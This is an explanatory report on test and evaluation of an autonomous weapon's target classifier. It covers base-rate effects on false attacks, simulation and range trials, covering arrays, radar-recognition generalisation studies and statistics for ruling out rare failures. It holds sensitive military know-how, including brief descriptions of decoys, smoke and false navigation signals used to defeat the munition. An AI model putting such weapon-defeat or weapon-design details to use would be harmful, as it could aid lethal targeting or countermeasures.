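Developers divide their labelled pictures into three sets. They train the network on the first and use the second to adjust its settings. Testers hold back the third until the end, so that they can test the network on pictures not used to train or adjust it. They record how many launchers it finds, how many other objects it mistakes for launchers, and how long it takes.

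Scores on held-out pictures can still overstate how well the network recognises targets. If pictures of one launcher, taken in one field on one afternoon, went into all three sets, the network may score well by recognising the field. Careful testers therefore hold back every picture from certain sites, days and vehicles. Labels can also be wrong. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, argue that training data need their own verification and validation, much as simulators do.

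When the network makes mistakes, testers need to know whether engineers can fix them. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit centre that does research for the Pentagon, illustrates this in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) with the example of a radar that detects movement. A fast vehicle stands out clearly from the ground behind it, so if the radar misses one, something is broken and engineers can fix it. A slow vehicle is hard to tell from trees moving in the wind, and raising the detection threshold to remove false alarms also removes real detections. A parked vehicle may look the same to the radar as its background, whatever the engineers do. No theory predicts which scenes will be easy for a new classifier and which will be impossible, so testers have to find out by trying.

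### Why a good test score can mean many false attacks

Suppose an early version of the classifier is tested on a held-out set of 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles. It gives a score above 0.95 to 98 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the other vehicles, so it is right about 98.5 per cent of the test set. The munition then searches farmland for 40 minutes and passes over 1,000 vehicles, two of which are launchers.

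| | Held-out test set | 40 minutes over farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 5,000 | 2 |
| Other vehicles | 5,000 | 998 |
| Launchers scoring above 0.95 | 4,900 | about 2 |
| Other vehicles scoring above 0.95 | 50 | about 10 |
| Share of high scores that are launchers | 99% | about 16% |

The classifier has the same error rates over the farmland as it had in the laboratory. It still mistakes one other vehicle in a hundred for a launcher, but the farmland has so many other vehicles that these mistakes outnumber the launchers. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. A high score multiplies the odds that an object is a launcher by 0.98 ÷ 0.01, or 98. In the test set the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 98 to 1, but over the farmland they start at 2 to 998 and end at about 1 to 5.

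The real munition would dive at the first object that met its target criteria, and about five times out of six that object would be the wrong one. A test version that logged each intended dive and kept flying would record about 15 false attacks per hour of search. That rate, like the accuracy figure in a legal review, means little unless testers also report how much traffic was in the search area.

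The example also shows that a confidence score can become misleading without any change in the software. Of the vehicles that scored above 0.95, 99 per cent were launchers in the test set, but only about 16 per cent were launchers over the farmland. To reach 99 per cent over the farmland, the classifier could mistake only about one in 50,000 other vehicles for a launcher. The held-out set is far too small to show an error rate that low. A classifier with five times that error rate would, more often than not, get through 5,000 other vehicles without an error.

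Developers could make the test set resemble the farmland, but then it would contain hardly any launchers. Sparrow and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in training. Developers commonly use a balanced set, with about as many targets as non-targets, and penalise false alarms more heavily to compensate. If they have few pictures of the rare target, they reuse them, and the network may learn the peculiarities of those few vehicles. Testing the network on other parts of the same collection doesn't help much, because the same few launchers appear in every part.

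### Simulators and the laboratory bench

In simulation, the munition's actual software controls a simulated flight over computer-generated terrain. The simulator records what every object really is, so testers can calculate all four measures automatically. A program can also vary the sun, the weather, the camera noise and the position of every vehicle, producing scenes that nobody would have thought to write by hand. The Department of Defense says that simulations running faster than real time can examine "trillions of scenarios". Testers can use the results to map the conditions in which false attacks start to increase, since those are the conditions to try on a range.

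The program varies only what someone has told it to vary, so if nobody included snow, no run will contain it. A simulated thermal image of a crane lorry is also someone's estimate of what a warm one looks like. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper on the ethics of developing such weapons, argues for using data from actual conditions when the risks of deployment are especially high. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live tests and recommends government-owned simulators, so that the weapon's developer does not also create the test.

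Testers then run the software on the munition's own computer, set up on a bench, and feed it simulated camera pictures at normal speed. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing, and it mostly checks timing. Suppose the programmers wrote the three-second rule as "60 frames in a row" because their workstation handled 20 frames a second. The munition's smaller processor slows to eight frames a second when it gets hot, so 60 frames take seven and a half seconds. The target may have moved by then, and a late abort may fall inside the last two seconds. Tests on stored pictures would not have revealed this problem. However, the bench test doesn't reproduce vibration or dust on the lens.

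### Trials on the range

For the live trials, testers replace the warhead with ballast and recording equipment. They may first fly the cameras and classifier on a cheap, well-understood aircraft, so that a software fault doesn't destroy a new munition. On the range they set out launchers, crane lorries and farm vehicles, and record what the munition dives at and what it ignores. To test aborts, they might drive a launcher out of the search area by remote control when the munition is halfway through its dive.

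Testers can also mix real and simulated equipment. A real munition might fly over an empty range while a computer inserts launchers into its camera feed. This lets testers stage an attack beside a crowded market without endangering anyone, but the simulator limits how realistic the feed can be.

Flights are expensive, so statisticians help choose them. Four conditions with three settings each, such as three heights and three kinds of weather, make 81 combinations. By flying 27 carefully chosen combinations, testers can usually estimate each condition's average effect. They may still miss a fault that appears in only one combination, such as low sun and a folded crane boom.

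Testers can also plot false attacks per hour as developers correct faults, and extend the curve to estimate when the munition will meet its requirement. The Department of Defense cautions that most such models don't account for a change of environment, so a curve from a desert range won't predict the rate of false attacks in a port. The range trials do give testers a modest number of measurements they can trust, which they can also use to check the simulator that produced all the others.

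### Recording the machine's internal decisions

Suppose the munition hits the right launcher on all 20 flights of a trial, but the range crew always parked the launcher on the same concrete pad, and the classifier has learned to respond to the pad. Someone who saw only the hits would pass the munition. In the field, it would ignore launchers on grass and might attack a bus on concrete.

Testers can catch this if they record what happens inside the software. Haugh and colleagues use the term "cognitive instrumentation" for any measurement of the internal states of the modules that make a system autonomous. The munition's log might include each object's score, the part of the picture that most affected it, the estimated position and the state of the three-second timer. Testers could then cover the pad with a tarpaulin and see whether the score dropped.

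Sparrow and colleagues want such records to show at which stage a decision went wrong. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, writing before investigators had reported. The software might have mistaken her for a plastic bag, misjudged where she was, wrongly predicted that she would be clear of the road, or recognised the danger and left the braking to the human driver. A bystander could not have told these four failures apart, but each needs a different repair. The National Transportation Safety Board later established that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, each time discarding the history it needed to predict her path.

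A log can also show that a machine's information was correct but incomplete. For the captured launcher under tow, the log would contain the correct label and position but no entry for who holds the vehicle. Further training on pictures of launchers would not help. The engineers would have to add a new source of information, or the commander would have to add a new restriction.

Some researchers hope that machines will report their own reasons. Haugh and colleagues call this promising but point out that somebody would still have to check the reports against the machine's internal states. A person can learn nothing from a full list of a network's internal numbers, and a short extract may leave out the number that mattered. The guidebook acknowledges that resources for recording internal states are currently lacking. A small munition also has limited space and power for recording equipment.

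### Soldiers and a mock enemy

In operational tests, testers count false attacks and missed targets, and they also watch how soldiers use the munition. A tired lieutenant may draw the search box across a main road because the map display doesn't show roads at that scale. The munition would then work as designed, but in an area where it should not have been sent. Engineers testing the weapon themselves would probably never discover this problem.

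By the third day, the soldiers playing the enemy may have learned that the munition will dive at a farm trailer with a heater inside. The Department of Defense advises testers to try threats in combination as well as singly, because two tricks that fail alone may work together. Smoke alone might only delay the munition, and a false navigation signal alone might only move its search area to an empty hillside, but a false signal combined with smoke over the boundary of a town could be lethal.

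These trials are the most realistic that testers can arrange, but testers run fewer of them than of most other tests. People who play villagers know that nothing will explode. The mock enemy may also be a poor copy of the real one because, according to the guidebook, adversaries hide their plans and mislead American observers about them. The final judgement of whether the weapon is effective and suitable is partly a matter of opinion.

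### The assurance case

By now the testers have hazard lists, held-out scores, simulator runs, bench timings and flight logs, but none of these is enough by itself to justify fielding the munition. The Department of Defense recommends combining them in an assurance case, which is an argument from evidence like the British safety case but can also cover security and fitness for purpose. The argument starts with a main claim, which is broken into smaller claims until each is specific enough for a piece of evidence to support.

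The main claim about the munition might be that it will make fewer than one false attack per 1,000 hours of search over open country with no more than 30 civilian vehicles an hour in view. One supporting claim would be about the classifier's error rate on civilian vehicles, and another would be that the munition stays inside the search area when navigation signals are false. The people making the argument must also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. For example, every farm vehicle in the held-out set might come from one country. They must then answer each defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies.

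The weakest part of testing is often the connection between the evidence and the claim it is meant to support. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and the assumptions behind them. They conclude that test results can satisfy every procedural requirement without justifying conclusions about behaviour in the field. Narrow claims with stated limits are better supported than broad ones. They studied AI agents that choose their own sources and keep memories between tasks. The munition does neither, so its behaviour should be more stable from one flight to the next, but its testers still have to justify using results from the range to predict its behaviour in the field.

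An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry (2009) found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Listing defeaters can partly correct for this assumption, provided that some of the people looking for them want to find them.

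### IDA's case against relying on acceptance tests

IDA argues that the usual sequence of fault-finding, operational and acceptance tests cannot show that an autonomous system is dependable, because the tests cannot include every situation in which it will have to decide what to do.

Engineers don't need to test a rifle in every situation, because they understand how heat and dirt affect it. If it works at freezing point and at 40 degrees, they can be fairly sure that it works at 20. Sparrow and colleagues argue that complex autonomous software gives no such assurance, because a small change in its inputs can produce a large change in its behaviour. Random sampling does not solve the problem, in their view, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise in use, even before an enemy interferes. They accept that ordinary tests work for simple automation such as anti-lock brakes, which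 respond to a few readings. The munition's rule about scores and seconds is as simple as a brake's, but its classifier is more complex.

IDA's researchers propose judging an autonomous weapon on all the available evidence, including what testers learn from inside the software. They point out that armed forces already accept explosives this way. Analysts conclude that the chance of a catastrophic accident with an explosive is below one in a million, or one in ten million, although nobody could run enough trials to measure it.

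Fuze design is a weaker precedent than it seems, because a classifier's repeated checks are not independent. A fuze designer might fit two locks that each fail once in 1,000 times, and multiply the figures to get a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. The multiplication is sound because the locks fail for different reasons. If the munition's classifier misidentifies a crane lorry once, it will very likely do so again on a second look. A check by a different kind of sensor would be more independent, though the same decoy might fool both.

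IDA has also suggested changing what approval means. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) examines licensing such systems on the basis of accumulated evidence. The 2025 guidebook contains a similar proposal, under which a weapon would gain approval one task at a time, as a human trainee does. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, expects that several authorities may share the decision, for example one for safety and another for cybersecurity. IDA found that the bodies that certify weapon safety already had too little connection with development and with other testing, and dividing the decision could make this worse.

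The munition's first licence might cover desert with little traffic, and a later one might cover farmland. Before granting the second licence, officials would have to decide how much of the evidence from the desert also applied to farmland.

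## Why tests cannot cover every environment

Testers cannot fly the munition everywhere a commander might send it, because the number of possible conditions grows far faster than any test programme could. Officials therefore have to judge how far evidence from the desert applies to farmland. Coverage means how much of the range of possible conditions the tests have sampled. Flying the same trial a hundred times shows how much the results vary under one set of conditions, but it does not increase coverage.

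### How 15 factors make a billion cases

The Department of Defense's guidebook lists factors that can change how an autonomous system behaves. Weather includes temperature, cloud, rain, wind, visibility and the angle of the sun. Terrain includes plants, buildings, snow and the colour of the ground. The background may contain vehicles, pedestrians, animals and radio traffic. The enemy may act in many different ways, and friendly forces may be absent or numerous. According to the guidebook, the number of possible conditions and scenarios "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions".

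A small number of factors can produce over a billion test cases. Suppose testers choose 15 factors and allow each only four levels, such as dawn, midday, dusk and night for light. Each added factor multiplies the number of cases by four, so there are 4¹⁵, or 1,073,741,824. At ten live trials a day, testing each case once would take about 294,000 years. A simulator that needs ten seconds per case would take about 340 years on one machine.

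A thousand machines would finish the simulated cases in about four months. Five more factors would multiply the work by 1,024, and the same machines would then need almost 350 years. Four levels per factor are also very coarse. A tester who sorts all vegetation into four kinds may have to group olive groves with pine forests. A single run of each case would also provide little evidence about failures that happen only occasionally under the same conditions.

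Each test case also needs a correct answer to compare with the result. A simulator supplies most of these answers, but only people can judge whether the munition should attack a launcher parked against a clinic, and they can't make that kind of judgment a billion times.

### Designed experiments

Test designers have long known how to learn about many cases from a few. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car tyre, which nobody can test on every combination of surface, temperature, wetness and bend. But engineers know which of these factors matter, and physics gives them good reason to expect grip to change gradually between tested points. They can therefore test a few well-chosen combinations and fit a statistical model to the results to predict the rest. Statisticians call this a designed experiment, and the 27 range flights chosen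 from 81 combinations were one.

Testers can run far fewer cases if they assume that interactions among three or more factors are small enough to ignore. With 15 factors at four levels, a model that gives each factor its own separate effect has 46 unknown numbers, one for the baseline and three for each factor. Allowing every pair of factors to interact adds 945 more. Testers then need at least 991 different cases to estimate them all, instead of a billion.

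Tate and Sparrow, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, argue that engineers can use test results to infer performance in untested environments only when they know which factors matter and there aren't too many of them. Performance must also change smoothly between the tested points, and engineers must know in advance where it might change abruptly. Tate and Sparrow doubt that autonomous systems will generally meet all these requirements, since no theory predicts how their software will behave.

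### Covering every pair or triple

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of levels for any two factors appears at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three or four factors. The aim is to trigger each possible fault at least once, without estimating the size of each factor's effect.

The five flights below cover every pair of levels for four factors. Five is the fewest flights that can do this, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing every combination of the four factors' levels would take 16 flights.

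| Flight | Light | Ground | Weather | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | desert | clear | none |
| 2 | day | farmland | rain | present |
| 3 | night | desert | rain | present |
| 4 | night | farmland | clear | present |
| 5 | night | farmland | rain | none |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. But the list has no flight over farmland in clear weather during the day, which may be the munition's most common mission. These flights would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present, so testers usually add the ordinary cases by hand or use an array that covers every combination of three conditions. For these four factors, eight flights would be enough for such an array.

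Arrays save more flights as the number of factors grows, because each flight tests many combinations at once. With 15 factors, one flight contains 455 different triples. There are 29,120 triples of levels to cover, so 64 flights would be enough if no flight repeated a triple from another, but real arrays do repeat some. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) needed 151 tests to cover every triple for ten factors with four levels each, while choosing tests at random would have taken about 914.

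They also give a rule for the number of tests, which grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of levels and t is the number of factors in each combination to be covered. By this rule, 15 factors at four levels would need about 180 flights to cover every triple, or 18 days at ten flights a day. Adding factors requires few extra tests because n appears only inside the logarithm, but covering larger combinations requires many more. For 20 factors with five levels each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 tests to cover every triple and 3,019 to cover every group of four.

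The case for testing only small combinations of factors rests on records of real software failures. In a NASA database system, 67 per cent of the failures needed only one factor to trigger them, 93 per cent needed no more than two, and 98 per cent no more than three. In the medical devices, web browser and web server that NIST also studied, no failure needed more than six. But these records include only failures that somebody noticed and traced, which is less likely to happen when a failure needs eight conditions at once.

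Planted faults avoid that problem. Researchers at Siemens had made 41 faulty versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The module has 12 inputs, whose values can be combined in 460,800 ways. When Kuhn and colleagues tested the versions, covering every pair of input values exposed 53 per cent of the faults, and covering every combination of five exposed all of them. This is good evidence for arrays, but it also shows that testing only pairs can miss nearly half the faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive" if no failure involves more factors than the array covers in combination.

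Arrays also depend on the assumption that one test can represent every value within a level. Many factors vary continuously, and testers have to divide them into levels before they can build an array, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out. Suppose testers divide the sun's height into four bands, one of them from 10 to 30 degrees, and always test that band with the sun at 25 degrees. If the munition classifies a crane lorry as a launcher only when the sun is between 12 and 14 degrees, it can pass an array that covers every triple and still attack crane lorries on winter mornings.

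### Why learned software is different

Most of the failure records come from code written by people. Programmers write conditions such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2", and few of these have seven parts, so a few factors are usually enough to trigger a faulty one. The munition's classifier instead calculates each score from thousands of pixel values together. Nothing in its design prevents a failure from depending on more than six factors, or the score from changing as the sun climbs from 12 degrees to 25.

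In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how far accuracy can fall in unfamiliar places. Shaya trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in airborne radar images of two open landscapes, one of sandstone and one of bare soil. The network was 96.8 per cent accurate on other images of those landscapes. On images from a factory site, a city and a wood, it was 22.8 per cent accurate, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

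To find out why, Shaya repeated the experiment twice, first with the vehicle blanked out of every image, then with everything blanked out except the vehicle's immediate surroundings.

| What the network received | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In familiar scenes, the network could name about three vehicles in four from images with no vehicle in them. The classifier that responds to a concrete pad has the same fault. In new scenes, removing the background raised accuracy by eight percentage points, but only to 30.8 per cent. Most of the loss must therefore have had causes other than the background, perhaps including trees and buildings that hid parts of the vehicles or changed their radar reflections.

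Choosing levels is even harder for an older set of radar images. The images show ten types of mostly military vehicle on flat grassland, which a tester would probably list as one kind of ground. But when Shaya blanked out everything except a thin border of grass around the edge of each image, a network still picked the right vehicle type 73.3 per cent of the time. The network was using differences within the grassland that no tester would have thought to list.

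Shaya also varied how steeply the radar pointed down. Networks trained at 15 and 60 degrees scored about 73 per cent at those two angles but only about 57 per cent at 30 and 45 degrees. A tester who measured only at 15 and 60 degrees and assumed similar scores in between would have been wrong by about 15 percentage points. Shaya used a small, fixed number of images for each vehicle type, so more training data might reduce the drop.

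Uneven training data reduced accuracy further. In one experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at a steep angle, and the other ten had only images taken at an angle 45 degrees shallower. Accuracy on those ten at the steep angle was 9 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent when no type had steep training images. The network labelled most of their images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya suggests that it had learned to treat the steep view itself as evidence for the types shown that way in its training images. The munition's developers could easily create the same problem by collecting images of launchers from every angle and of crane lorries from only a few. A crane lorry seen from an unusual angle might then score as a launcher. However, Shaya's network had to choose one of the 40 types, and the experiment counted its choices without reporting how high the scores were, so it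 does not show how often such an error would pass a threshold of 0.95.

More than one network loses accuracy in new scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the civilian images, reports that ten methods scored between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent on the same change of scene. These results do not predict the munition's error rate, because its developers would train it on far more than two landscapes, and picking out launchers is probably easier than telling 40 civilian vehicles apart. But in these tests, a high score in familiar scenes was almost no guide to performance in new ones.

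In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from ordinary cameras in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify their type. The best scored close to 30 per cent on average precision, a measure that falls with missed objects, false alarms and badly placed outlines. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on footage from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial, though they did not train a detector on such images for comparison.

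Abrupt changes can also occur where testers would not look for them. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), researchers altered successful simulated drives to see which would end in failure. Failures rarely came from a single extreme value, such as a very short time to collision. In one scenario, failures came from altering drives in which the most critical encounter was with a vehicle more than 150 metres away. The analysis described each encounter by only three features, so it gives no evidence that failures need many factors. A few unremarkable values can be enough, and testers who try only the extremes would miss them.

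Covering arrays are still useful for learned software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends them for neural networks that detect objects, plus random tests to catch faults that only larger combinations trigger. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2024), Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues say that such methods "can add confidence" in autonomous systems, a much weaker claim than "effectively exhaustive". An array of 180 flights would probably reveal many of the munition's faults. If it revealed none, testers would have much less reason to trust the result than with ordinary code.

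### Which gaps money would close

A condition can go untested because testers knew about it but didn't get to it, because they could not reproduce it, or because nobody thought of it. A larger budget helps with all three, but to very different degrees.

Testers may have listed snow at dusk over a harbour without anyone having flown in those conditions. Money closes most of this gap by paying for flights, computers and images. A programme that covers every combination of three conditions can go on to combinations of four, but it will never cover every possible combination. Images are also expensive. The civilian radar images took eight people six months to collect and 14 labellers about four months to label, and the whole project lasted nearly two years but covered only five scenes. The team flew mostly at night and never in rain, and two of the scenes contain only 11 of the 40 vehicle types.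 A camera-based classifier would also have needed images taken in daylight and bad weather.

It is often easier to shorten the list of environments than to test them all. Makers of automated cars declare the conditions in which a car may drive itself and then sample those conditions systematically. Richard and colleagues suggest doing the same for military AI agents, so that testers claim coverage only of the declared conditions. If the munition's declared conditions were dry open country in daylight, its testers could leave out the harbour and the snow. Shaya suggests a similar rule for viewing angles. Software would refer an image to an analyst if its training data had no images from a nearby angle. The munition has no analyst available, so it could abort the attack instead.

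Other conditions, such as a crowded city below the munition, are well known but cannot be reproduced on a test range. With more money, testers could fly an unarmed munition over a real city in peacetime and log every dive it would have made, which would show how it handles real traffic and rooftops. But a city under attack looks different. Families pile furniture onto lorries, drivers switch off their headlights, and a power cut changes what appears warm or cold in the thermal image. A simulator can include all of this, but according to the guidebook, there is little high-fidelity data to build such scenes from. Testers would need recordings from real wars to check whether the simulated scenes were accurate.

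A capable enemy is just as hard to reproduce, because it hides its plans. With more money, testers can buy captured equipment and train a better mock enemy, but they still won't know how closely the imitation resembles the real one.

A larger testing budget helps least with conditions that nobody listed, because more tests of the listed conditions reveal nothing about the others. NIST's *Autonomous Systems Assurance* calls for ways to measure whether tests adequately cover the conditions a system may meet in the real world. Even a good measure must compare the tests with a description of those conditions, which people have to supply.

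Soldiers also use weapons in ways that testers had no reason to consider. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, an American laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. People were there to notice if the change went badly, but an autonomous munition used in a new way would operate without anyone monitoring it.

According to Tate and Sparrow, programme managers usually deal with identified risks that have perhaps a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For a complex autonomous system, they must produce evidence that convinces people outside the programme that catastrophic risks nobody has identified are extremely rare. A bigger budget can pay for more hazard analysts, with more varied experience, and for trials in more countries, and each will probably add to the list of known risks. If the last 200 flights in new places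 added nothing, that would be some reassurance, but mainly about places and enemies like those already tried.

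## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Testers can calculate how much reassurance a run of flights without failures gives for the conditions they sampled, and it is usually less than they hoped. Even after 300 live trials without a wrong attack, the munition could still be making about one wrong attack in every 100 missions.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the munition has a fixed probability p of making a wrong attack on each flight, and that no flight affects another. The chance of one flight without a wrong attack is 1 − p, and the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 flights, that chance is about one in five million if p is 5 per cent, but about three in four if p is 1 in 1,000.

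Testers have to draw a line between these cases, and by convention they draw it at 5 per cent. They reject any value of p that would produce so clean a record less than one time in 20. The largest value they cannot reject is called the 95 per cent upper limit, and it solves the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

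| Failure rate to rule out | Clean flights needed | Time at ten flights a day | Flights needed if one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 820 years | about 4.7 million |

With 300 clean flights, the upper limit on the munition's failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the army used 10,000 munitions, it could not rule out about 100 bad attacks. With the 500 clean flights discussed earlier, the figure would be about 60.

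The 1 in 100 figure is an upper limit. The munition's true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 flights can't show that. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would complete 300 flights without a failure 97 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would do so 74 per cent of the time. Officials therefore learn very little from a clean record about which of the two they are buying.

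The same arithmetic applies to hours of search. The claimed rate in the munition's assurance case was fewer than one false attack per 1,000 hours of search over quiet open country. Supporting that claim with flights alone would take about 3,000 hours over such country without a false attack, or 4,500 flights of 40 minutes each. At ten flights a day, the trial would last 15 months.

### What one failure costs

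If one flight fails, testers have to calculate the probability that a munition with an unacceptable failure rate p would fail at most once in n flights, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this probability to 0.05 means they need about 4.7/p flights in total, as shown in the last column of the table. If two flights fail, they need about 6.3/p.

Testers need to choose the rule before they start. If they plan 299 flights, see one failure, and only then decide to continue to 473, a munition with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent, and a third chance would raise it further.

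A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good weapons. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 100 requires, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one wrong dive in 299 flights and being rejected. Allowing one failure makes that mistake less likely but requires 174 more flights.

In practice, engineers who see a wrong dive will want to repair the software. The earlier flights will then have tested only the old version, so on a strict view the count goes back to zero.

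### From airliners to driverless taxis

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone used it as an argument about weapons. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. A computer that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

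The two NASA researchers also checked whether debugging would reduce the testing needed. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging slows down. Testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults cause failures only rarely. In the testing of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error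 only once in 5,000 years of running.

Neither paper shows that software cannot be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' lost service a year, but they argue that nobody could have known this before the exchanges had run for a very long time. Safety engineers still accept much of this argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

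These targets are far stricter than anything an army would require of the munition. The British nuclear guideline that Littlewood and Strigini cite is a more useful comparison. It let designers assume a failure probability no lower than 1 in 10,000 each time safety-critical software has to act, and any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safeguards. Showing 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for software on a test bench but not for a munition that has to fly.

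In *Driving to Safety*, the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

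Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, has driven almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than average human drivers would have had on the same roads, or about three crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence that the cars cause less serious harm than people do in those cities. The evidence is weaker for deaths alone, because the figure combines them with serious injuries.

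The figures support the RAND argument as much as they counter it, because Waymo gathered its miles by carrying passengers after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. It describes the crash data as a check made afterwards, and it approves each new software release by other means. An army that copied this approach would field the munition first and then count the people the weapon killed by mistake.

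Even that requires a count of uses as well as errors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, notes that American companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. A military register of wrong strikes would have the same problem if it left out the number of launches.

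### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything testers knew before the first flight. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge through a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Each flight without a failure then shifts some of the probability from high rates to low ones.

The oldest version treats all failure rates from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before testing. After t flights without a failure, the estimated chance that the next one fails is 1/(t + 2), known as Laplace's rule, or about 0.3 per cent after 300 flights. This is lower than the 1 per cent limit because it is a best estimate, while the limit is the highest failure rate that the tests can't rule out.

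*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to each driving condition separately and weights the results by how often vehicles meet each one. Suppose half the munition's missions are over desert and half over farmland, but testers flew 290 of their 300 clean flights over desert. The estimated failure rate is 0.5/292 + 0.5/12, or about 4.3 per cent. An equal split of flights would have given 0.7 per cent.

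A prior that treats all failure rates alike saves almost no testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who began with no opinion about the failure rate should, after a failure-free period, give even odds that the system will last as long again. For example, after a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is even. Assessors can save a lot of testing only if they start with a prior that already favours low failure rates, and they have to defend that prior.

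Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The assessor might state only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" some figure. Many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim under test.

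Suppose officials want 95 per cent confidence that the munition's failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. Before the trials, they are 80 per cent confident that it is no worse than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior consistent with that belief puts 80 per cent probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 20 per cent on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 4 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Each flight without a failure multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so officials need 1,731 such flights. Other starting beliefs give very different numbers.

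| Confidence before the trials that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or better | Clean flights needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 or better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

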